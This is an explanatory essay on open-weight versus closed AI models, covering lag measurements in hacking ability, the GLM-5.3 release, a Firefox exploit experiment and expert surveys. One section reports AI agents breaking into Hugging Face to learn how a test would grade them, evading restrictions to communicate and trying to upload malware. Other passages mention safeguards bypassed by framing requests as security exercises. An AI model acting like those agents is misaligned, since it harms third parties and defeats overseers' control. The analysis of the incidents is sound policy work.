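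People who want to stop frontier development do not necessarily want to ban open weights. In the LessWrong post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the main danger is AI that repeatedly improves itself until nobody can contain it. Current open models are not capable enough to start this process, and the smaller developers who might use them lack the computing power. The frontier laboratories' internal models are far ahead at AI research, and the gap is probably widening, so a ban on open weights would miss the systems that matter most. The author works for a company that serves open-weight models, but calls for strict limits on the developers of the most capable models.

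How far ahead those laboratories are depends on what is compared. Raschka measured a small gap of about three months, but only between public models. The gap could be considerably larger if the comparison included internal models and differences in computing power that public test scores do not measure. If AI research is accelerating, three months may also bring more progress than it used to.

Alexander reaches a similar view of open weights for different reasons. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in August 2026, he says that he, like most AI safety organisations, has stayed quietly neutral on the issue. He expects closed models to stay about six months ahead, which would give their developers time to prepare for dangerous open ones. He also sees open weights as one of the easier ways for people to remain independent of AI companies.

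He does expect open weights to become unsustainable eventually, but he would wait for events to persuade governments. Governments rarely prepare for disasters and usually react strongly after the first small one. If AI first makes biological attacks twice as effective, a minor attack would probably lead to a ban long before AI made them a thousand times as effective. But he thinks a superintelligence would hide its intentions until it could win, so people cannot wait for a warning in that case.

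A ban after the first attack would leave existing weights in circulation, so Alexander's reasoning works only if the warning comes while the published models are still fairly weak. He admits that AI may improve faster than rare attacks occur. His reassurance about takeover also depends on the closed models themselves being under control, since six months' notice is useful only in that case, and he acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to ensure it.

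A slowdown would also shorten the lead over open models that makes them seem manageable. If American laboratories stopped while developers elsewhere continued, the best open-weight models could reach the old frontier within months and then pass it. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* raises a similar problem with the AI 2027 scenario, in which the leading American company slows down but open models play no part. A lasting pause would therefore have to cover everyone with enough computing power to advance the frontier, including those who publish their weights, but it need not ban models already in circulation.

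In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators embedded in the company and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Jake Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, replied in *An open letter to Dario* (2026) with a proposal to use openness to slow AI development. He called for a law requiring any model that a company offers to the public to have open weights. Developers would earn less from a model that competitors could copy on its first day, so they would have less reason to spend billions on the next one. But the law would exempt internal models. A laboratory that cared mainly about reaching superintelligence could keep its best systems to itself, and the public would know less about them than it does now.

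Someone would also have to enforce the limits. Mowshowitz notes that many critics respond to any talk of international coordination by calling it "international tyranny". Inspectors who could count chips and stop training runs would hold real power, though less than a government that ran the only superintelligence. People who distrust every possible enforcer will find it hard to support a ban, even if they agree with Soares about the danger.

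Several people combine these responses. Amodei wants a strong regulator and signed the pacing letter, Hassabis's standards body could coordinate a slowdown, and Buterin would pair spread-out defences with a central pause button. The table shows what someone would need to believe to rely mainly on one response.

| Belief | Single project | A few supervised companies | Spread control and build defences | Slow or stop the frontier |
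|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ceiling | So high that the first to reach it gains a decisive advantage | High enough to make frontier models dangerous within a few years | High, but leaving time to build defences | High enough for AI to improve itself beyond human control |
| Difficulty of controlling AI | Solvable if racing stops | Manageable if tests reveal dangers in time | Manageable if people keep directing the systems | Too hard to solve at the current pace |
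| Offence-defence balance | Favours attackers, so capabilities must not spread | Favours attackers until defenders have had time to prepare | Defence can keep pace if people invest in it | Secondary, because the main danger is the AI itself |
| Trust in the centre | High trust in whoever runs the project | Enough trust in the supervisor, with rival companies as a check | Low trust in any government or company | Enough trust in those who enforce the limits, but little in developers |

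## How far open models trail closed ones, and what happened when one caught up in hacking ability

Several of these positions, including Alexander's view that open weights are tolerable for now, depend on how long closed models stay ahead. The *open-closed lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. In July 2026 a British government institute published its first measurement of this lag for hacking ability. A month later, a Chinese company released an open-weight model that could build attacks about as well as Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview.

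### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explained why the lag matters. Training the best model in the world costs more every year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

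A government can track who is building the next frontier model, because few people have the machines to do it. But to keep a given ability away from everyone, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, it has to watch more people each year. Toner compares this to a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to suspect anyone who owns a large plot of land.

She still thinks society should prepare for the danger. She calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an *adaptation buffer*, a limited time when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can act on it. Governments could help power companies rework their security, or pay for defensive software that uses the newest models before attackers have anything similar. They could also guard against disease by screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

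The buffer can be longer than the lag because it begins when people can clearly forecast a capability, which may be before any model has it. Toner therefore sees two ways to lengthen it. Developers can delay open release, or researchers can forecast better, for example by running trials of how much a model helps people make biological weapons. If a forecast came a year before the first closed model reached the capability, defenders would gain a year without anyone restricting anything.

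Toner limits her argument to misuse. She is much less confident that people could adapt to AI systems that act against human intentions, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. She also doubts that the buffer would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years. But she finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two, which is close to her own view. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how long the buffer is and how much defenders can do in that time.

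### Measuring the lag

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag by matching each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that did about as well, then counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tests of particular skills. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest eight require a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each test.

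GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind. In AISI's unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The lag was larger on long tasks. AISI built a simulated company network in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going. Clark suspects that open-weight models can look very strong but generalise less well than closed ones.

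The simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company. But AISI did not try hard to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. At advertised prices, a full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, compared with $46 for the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro, also open, so someone who waits for an open model to catch up can afford more attempts with it.

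The American government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found that the model matched Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI found the model's general ability closer to that of a closed model from December 2025. The model was therefore four months behind in hacking and six months behind in general ability.

In October, Barry of Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reported a longer lag for GLM-5.3, the next version, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Part of the difference from AISI's figure may come from how the lag is counted. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the model as level with the best closed models of "6-7 months ago". Counting back from late October gives roughly the date when Mythos Preview appeared, whereas AISI counts between release dates.

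AISI repeated the exercise in December with harder simulated networks. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot's newest model did about as well on three of them as a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. Neither model could complete the hardest network. Moonshot offered its model through its own interface in October, about four months after Anthropic's release, and published the weights in November, about five months after it. The November date matters more for misuse, because Moonshot controlled access until then.

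| Published in 2026 | Source | What the test covered | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | AISI | 70 short hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July | AISI | Long attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| July | CAISI | Hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| October | Barry | Index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| December | AISI | Three harder simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4–5 months |
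| December | Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

AISI concludes that the lag has stayed about the same since July, but that the models anyone can download have become considerably more capable. Two closed models from spring 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If the lag stays steady, open models make a similar jump a few months later, so defenders have the same amount of time to prepare for a much bigger change.

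### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it warned that hacking abilities like the model's would soon spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, later collected blunter warnings from others. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that if criminals or hostile states got the model, "it would be an actual disaster." Mowshowitz wrote that attackers would have undisclosed flaws to exploit in essentially all the world's software, and that "it would be chaos."

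Anthropic gave Mythos to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. By June, AISI official Andrew Strait estimated that open models were perhaps five to seven months behind the leading systems (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). AISI warned that open models could soon match Mythos.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 arrived in July but did not reach that level. *Kimi K3*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, estimated that the model had cut the general lag from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. In hacking, the model still trailed by a wide margin. AISI and CAISI tested it together on ExploitBench, which tracks how far a model gets towards a working *exploit* (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser. CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32%, better than GLM-5.2, while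 the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company had trained the model specifically to find security flaws and considered it capable enough to warrant holding back the weights for two weeks of testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented the release as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos, arguing that small security teams and open-source programmers should have advanced defensive tools too.

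The buffer did have this weakness. Between April and August, only the defenders Anthropic had chosen could use Mythos Preview to search their own code. A volunteer outside the scheme who maintained a widely used program could benefit from flaws others found, but had no comparable model until attackers had one too.

Z.ai released the weights after the two weeks, under a licence that allows almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that the release lent credibility to both sides of the debate. Z.ai took the risk seriously enough to delay, but the delay was a temporary safeguard, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic required organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. GLM-5.3's weights came out a little under five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

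In September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, and an Anthropic analysis by Fasano and colleagues then compared it directly with Mythos Preview. In 410 attempts each, GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 56. With so few successes, a difference of six could easily be chance. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic benefits commercially from such a comparison, but AISI and CAISI had also found in their tests that Chinese open models had weak safeguards.

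GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but it still trailed the leading closed models of October at carrying out whole operations. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though the leading closed models did better, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports.

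### Lambert's prediction and its revision

On 6 October, more than a month after the release, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights. He expected that security incidents would have clearly increased, but that existing trends would have sped up rather than the level of risk suddenly changing. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He added that people who warned about open models had made a falsifiable prediction of unprecedented harm and were "set up to be wrong".

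GLM-5.3 is weaker evidence for this claim than it looks, because defenders had already been using Mythos Preview for months when it became public. An accident in April would have given attackers Mythos Preview before anyone had used it to repair software. The quiet September suggests that release was tolerable after defenders had a head start, but it does not show what would have happened without one.

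Lambert had drawn this distinction himself in July. He wrote in Interconnects that publishing Mythos at that point would do relatively minor harm, but that open weights for a model alone at the frontier, as Mythos was when Anthropic announced it, would pose serious risks. He called open models' lag "our natural buffer". His October claim about a release in April went further than his July view.

Security specialists had other reasons to expect little immediate harm. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check software before releasing it. Saxe adds that a skilled, well-funded team could already break into any organisation it wanted, so better AI changes less for such a team than for defenders who were already losing. In his view, AI that helps people deceive others had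 been available for years without transforming crime.

In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) writes that criminals were already using AI to polish fraudulent emails and even to carry out parts of attacks. But in mid-September he saw little evidence that they commonly used it to exploit previously unknown flaws, probably because they still made plenty of money from flaws that were years old. This explains the calm but doesn't show that it will last, and Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job.

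*Vulnerability disclosures*, which are reports of flaws made so that others can repair them, then surged. So many were critical in the week of 19 October that people began to speak of "Black October". They included flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and in GitLab, which programmers use to store and share code. In a podcast that week, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong about open models. Their notes linked to an update that the PHP flaw "hasn't caused a disaster yet".

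In a partial revision published on 30 October, Lambert largely stood by the claim but was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He gave more credit to safety researchers who had reasonably predicted a period of instability. So far, he wrote, the chaos had been confined to organisations running large digital products. He thought the news that people who respond to break-ins were overstretched looked like "the system working".

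He also admitted that he should have said what "fine" meant. The prediction is hard to judge largely because he didn't. A month of emergency repairs is mild compared with a collapse of the power grid, but the people doing the repairs would hardly call it fine. Those who spoke of disaster and chaos had not given a threshold either. Lambert could therefore concede that a turbulent period had begun and still hold that open models were providing balance between attackers and defenders.

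### The time to patch

Epoch AI published the Firefox experiment on the same day as Lambert's revision. The experiment measures the *patch gap*, the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers, which is much shorter than the lag between open and closed models. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) is the full report that Ament and colleagues summarize.

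GLM-5.3 produced a working attack against all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. The researchers allowed it up to 48 hours each time, and its fastest attempt took 12. Firefox ships updates every week, so the model could finish well before the next one. The researchers avoided any refusal from Z.ai or other companies that host the model just by presenting the work as a security exercise.

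The figure of $1,000 per attack excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, and a similar sum on Chrome without success. Its researchers tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but few such hackers have a research team to set up the work. The attacks on the newest versions of Firefox also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, making similar attacks harder.

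The experiment shows a drawback of giving defenders a head start. Every flaw they find has to be repaired, and a published repair can show attackers where the flaw was. A project like Glasswing therefore protects people only if they get the updates before attackers can use the repairs to find and exploit the flaws. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship, and releasing them sooner. They don't say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

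### The breach of Hugging Face

The best-documented AI attack of the year involved closed models. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet during a test in July and broke into Hugging Face to find out how the test would grade them. More incidents came to light in the following weeks. OpenAI agents had used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions, and had tried to upload malicious software to a site that programmers rely on.

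AI safety researchers largely saw an alignment crisis, since the agents had pursued a goal in a way nobody wanted. They expect the problem to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. Others saw a failure of ordinary security. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames faulty test environments that security standards from years ago would have prevented, and suggests that Congress could require companies to report such incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan seek a middle ground between the two communities.

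Both sides of the dispute over open weights can cite the breach. Supporters of openness can point out that OpenAI controlled every copy of its models and still failed to contain them, so keeping the weights private did not protect Hugging Face. Supporters of restriction can reply that open-weight models may be capable of a similar breach within about six months, and that many of the people running them will be less careful than OpenAI. These arguments are compatible, since one is a reason not to trust closed laboratories and the other is a reason not to publish their models.

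The breach is weak evidence about the marginal risk of releasing a model, because it did not involve a release. It does show that the capability worked outside a simulation, which the tests by AISI and Irregular cannot show. It also shows a limit of the measured lag. Laboratories run powerful agents internally before outsiders can assess them, so the public's buffer before open models catch up may begin only when a company announces a model or something goes wrong.

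### Disclosures, attacks and proven use of open models

The events of 2026 fit into a single story, in which an open model caught up and the attacks began, only if the same event meets three conditions: it was an attack with real victims, AI made it possible, and the AI was an open-weight model.

| Event | Harm to real victims | Part played by AI | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox experiment | None | Model built the attack | Yes, GLM-5.3 |
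| October disclosures | None from a disclosure itself; reported hacks also rose | Lambert links the surge to AI | Use in attacks not established |
| Binance theft | About $6.3 billion stolen | Thieves hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools | None known |
| Hugging Face breach | Real break-in | Agents carried it out | No, OpenAI's closed models |

A disclosure means that someone found a flaw and told the people who could repair it. If defenders search harder with better tools, disclosures rise even when attacks do not. The October surge is therefore partly evidence of defenders' work, though after each disclosure, owners have to install the repair before attackers exploit the flaw. A count of flaws doesn't show whether owners are doing this in time. That would require knowing how many systems attackers entered before their owners updated them.

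The Binance theft did have victims. Lambert learned of it while writing his revision, and he warned that the cryptocurrency industry is a poor indicator of new harm because it has a long history of thefts. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), that only the hijacked tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI.

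Nothing in those accounts connects the theft to GLM-5.3 or any other open-weight model, so anyone who cites it as proof that open models are dangerous is relying on its timing, two months after a release. The theft is also weak support for restriction, because withholding weights would delay a state's hackers less than it would delay most other attackers.

However, the lack of a proven case is not strong evidence of safety. Saxe explains in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that models run privately suit criminals, who can use them at many stages of an attack with no company watching. Anthropic could see what criminals and spies were doing with Claude, so it was able to describe it. Known cases will therefore tend to involve closed models even if attackers prefer open ones.

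Anthropic had a reason to hold Mythos Preview back, since defenders used the months to find thousands of flaws, but the delay kept the ability out of circulation for less than half a year. The predicted disaster did not occur in the two months after GLM-5.3's release, though attackers may have been slow to adopt the model, and the earlier repairs may have prevented much of the harm. The case supports Toner's view better than it supports either permanent restriction or immediate release, but one case cannot show that the next buffer will be long enough.

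We can learn much less from it about biological weapons. AISI warns against generalising from its hacking tests to other capabilities, and there is good reason for caution because the defences differ. A five-month lag was long enough to find and fix a great many software flaws, but a country would need much longer to develop and distribute a vaccine.

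## What surveys show about forecasts and policy views

If forecasts of AI capability drive positions on open release and central control, people who expect more capable AI should favour different policies from people who expect less capable AI. Researchers can test this only by asking the same people about both. If one survey found that half of experts expect superintelligence within ten years, and another found that half want to restrict open weights, nobody could tell whether it was the same half. Most researchers who survey AI experts have focused on forecasts, and those who also asked about policy have mostly reported the answers separately.

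### Forecasts that progress has overtaken

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The survey went to 18,459 working email addresses in October 2023 and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A similar survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060.

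The wording of the questions changed the forecasts a lot. When the researchers asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date moved to 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Respondents who were asked for the chance of human-level AI by a fixed year put the 50% point 34 years away, while those asked for the year at which it reached a fixed chance put it 17 years away. Such forecasts are a rough measure, so comparing them with policy views tends to make a real link look weaker than it is.

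Some of the forecasts have already proved too slow. Respondents thought AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but Alpöge and Claude proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, about three years after the survey. Other forecasts have held up better. Respondents thought AI would take 19 years to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper, and when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had leading agents write papers in 2026, expert reviewers still rejected them.

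The 2047 date is therefore best read as a record of what researchers believed in 2023, though it is easy to mistake for a newer forecast. When a journal later published the study, PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* presented it as that month's release.

The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth round of a continuing panel of AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

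Even these forecasts started to go out of date before the round closed. METR measures how long a software task can be, in hours of human work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. The best model's figure was 1.5 hours when the round opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The panel's main advantage is that the same people answer repeatedly. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About a quarter of participants moved by more than one level, some of them downwards. Their policy views would be the most worth knowing, but the questions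 in that round were about forecasts, not policy.

The panel's answers hint that people can have high expectations of AI without fearing it. The institute also surveyed members of the public, who expected slower progress than the experts but were less hopeful about it. Only 42% of them thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. But the groups differ in many other ways, and a hopeful person could favour either open or closed models.

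The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research and received 475 responses, 67% of them from academics and 19% from people in corporate research. In a forum post about the results, van der Weij reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning, for example, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

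The 76% figure is also weak evidence that respondents expect a capability ceiling that would matter for release. Someone could agree with the majority and still expect a new method, such as LeCun's world models, to go further. A model can also be dangerous to release even if it falls well short of AGI.

AAAI asked one question about priorities. According to van der Weij, 77% of respondents prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Amodei and Narayanan could both endorse that priority, so the answers would not distinguish supporters of open weights from opponents.

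### What researchers have said about publishing

The most detailed evidence on publication comes from a 2019 survey by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They contacted 3,030 researchers who had papers at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey.

One question was whether research institutions should practise *pre-publication review* of work that might do harm. The researchers defined this as requiring a discussion of at least an hour that included the senior authors and could change a real decision, such as whether to leave out part of the work. Of those asked, 59% agreed and 33% disagreed.

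Another question was how openly researchers should share each part of their work. Of the respondents, 84% said researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model, roughly what people now call the weights. The average answer for trained models still favored sharing, falling between "researchers are encouraged to share" and "researchers need a very strong reason not to share". Many respondents evidently supported openness by default, with a serious discussion when something looked dangerous. In 2019 people were arguing about GPT-2, so the answers cannot show which models the same researchers would consider too dangerous to share today.

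Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents to suppose that a given organisation could strongly shape advanced AI, and to rate their trust in it from 0 to 3. Scientific associations and an imagined intergovernmental laboratory similar to CERN scored above 2. Researchers working in the United States gave the American military 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56. Views on whether a single project should control AI would therefore depend heavily on who ran the project.

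Grace and colleagues asked about policy only in general terms. About 35% of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% said faster progress would, and 27% preferred the current speed. Their questions about specific worries are more revealing. Of the respondents asked, 73% saw reason for substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups using AI to make things such as engineered viruses, and the same share did about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

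The first worry is a reason to restrict weights, and the second is a reason to fear concentrated control. Since the same people rated both, at least 46% must have been seriously concerned about both (73 + 73 − 100). Many researchers therefore fear both misuse and tyranny, which means they put both p and K high in the release inequality. Their position depends on which they think is larger.

### Polls about open models and AI held by one group

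Few surveys include direct questions about open models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), an economics paper, cites a 2025 poll by the website YouCongress in which AI experts were split on banning any future open-source model that "can be used to create weapons of mass destruction".

The wording takes the dangerous capability as given, which makes the split more informative. If people disagreed only about how capable models will become, they should have mostly agreed once that capability was assumed. The split suggests that a capability ceiling alone does not settle the matter, but it does not show that values explain the rest. Experts could still disagree about the other parts of p, or about whether a ban would work. They may also have understood "can be used" differently, since a good search engine can be used to help make a weapon. We also cannot infer much about the whole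 field from these experts without knowing how the site found them.

In 2023, Vitalik Buterin ran polls on social media asking people to choose between delaying advanced AI by a decade and having one group hold it, and respondents preferred the delay. This fits his view that many people fear a monopoly more than they want the technology soon. But he did not offer the option of rapid progress by many competing developers, which some respondents may have liked best. He also did not ask what respondents expected AI to be able to do, so the polls cannot show how their preferences relate to their forecasts.

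The respondents also selected themselves. People who follow the co-founder of a decentralized cryptocurrency network probably distrust central authority more than most, and those with strong feelings are more likely to vote. Even a large number of votes would only give a more precise estimate of this unusual group's views.

Self-selection can affect careful surveys too. Suppose half of all researchers are worried about AI, and 20% of the worried ones answer a survey but only 10% of the others do. The response rate is then 15%, the same as in the survey by Grace and colleagues, but two thirds of the answers come from worried people. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the survey vaguely in their invitations and offering participants $50. They also looked for signs of this bias and found none that would change the results much.

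Survey results can depend heavily on who takes part. In an Epoch AI forecasting exercise about AI progress in 2025, half of the participants expected human-level AI by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, only 38% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Epoch AI describes its participants' views as fairly common in the AI safety community. Although the participants were not representative of AI researchers, their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate.

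### Beliefs and policy views in the same people

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to testing the claim. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Two thirds were academics. Only about ten were safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme.

Respondents rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5), and said when they thought people should build AGI: never, eventually but not soon, soon, or as fast as possible. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that anyone could switch off a misbehaving system, and they wanted AGI sooner. Those who saw it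 as an agent that might develop its own drive to survive were more cautious. Agreement that people can always turn AI off averaged 3.4 among respondents who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who answered "never".

This result links beliefs about AI to a policy preference in the same people, but the beliefs are mainly about controlling AI. Field's diagram of the strongest correlations includes statements about AI's goals, switching it off and catastrophic risk. It omits the statement that existing methods can produce AGI, which 27% of respondents agreed with and which comes closest to addressing a technical ceiling. The policy question is also about when to build AGI, and people who want to wait may still disagree about whether to publish today's models.

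Field also measured how well respondents knew ideas from AI safety. One was *scalable oversight*, meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among people who knew it well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Another was *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. People more familiar with it tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in that view.

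Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with their 2019 data. Respondents who wanted more priority for safety research, or who knew more about it, were more likely to support pre-publication review. However, neither measure predicted how openly respondents thought researchers should share their work in general. The openness score could obscure a narrower link, because it averaged three randomly chosen items, and few people object to sharing results or descriptions of methods.

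*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports forecasts from 296 respondents to the same 2019 survey, who overall gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. The research team therefore has both forecasts and views on publishing trained models from many of the same people, but it published them in separate papers and did not relate them in the main results. Other researchers cannot make the comparison because the team promised respondents confidentiality and has not released their individual answers. The team could calculate the correlation and publish it without identifying anyone.

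| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Forecasts or beliefs about AI | Policy views | Compared in the same people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 17% | Date of human-level AI | Review, sharing, trust | Only safety concern and familiarity |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Dates, tasks, risks | Pace of progress, safety research | Reported separately |
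| Buterin's polls, 2023 | Self-selected | None | None | Delay or control by one group | No |
| AAAI, 2025 | 475 | Open to its community | Whether scaling leads to AGI | Priority of AGI | Reported separately |
| Field, 2025 | 111 | About 10% | Control, risk, current methods | When to build AGI | Yes |
| YouCongress, 2025 | AI experts | Unknown | Capability given in the question | Ban on dangerous open models | No |
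| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 264 in both rounds | Standing panel | Dates, tasks, importance | None in that round | No |

None of these surveys shows that people who forecast higher AI capability are more likely to support restricting open weights. Field's survey comes closest, but it links beliefs about control to a preference about timing. The claim that forecasts drive positions on openness still rests mostly on people's public arguments, where they have an incentive to present their views as consistent.

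### What else could produce a correlation

Even a strong correlation would not prove that forecasts cause policy views, because people may start from the policy. Someone who dislikes regulation has a reason to doubt forecasts of disaster, and someone who wants large companies under control has a reason to believe them. Employment could also influence both forecasts and policy views, since a company's commercial interests may shape what its staff expect and what they support.

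Social circles could also explain a link between forecasts and policy views. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the safety research. It is equally possible that people who are already worried seek out that research. Or they may join a community and pick up its vocabulary, forecasts and policy views together, so the three would be correlated even if none caused the others.

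Field tried to change people's beliefs, which could have helped separate these explanations. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages, including an extract from Aschenbrenner's essays and an ordinary news article that did not mention AGI. Their answers shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the reading had any effect. Since beliefs hardly changed, the experiment could not show whether changing them would also change policy preferences.

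Where people studied may also matter, and the regional pattern runs against the claim. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the others did. The 2019 survey also found shorter forecasts among researchers educated in Asia than among those educated in North America, though Zhang and colleagues warn that this result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made. In the same survey, researchers educated in Asia were more willing to share trained models, averaging 4.04 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.16 for those educated in North America. Only 45 and 34 people in these groups answered the question, and regional differences do not show how forecasts and policy views are related in individuals. But a survey that ignored where its respondents studied could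 easily miss a real link between forecasts and policy views, or find a false one.

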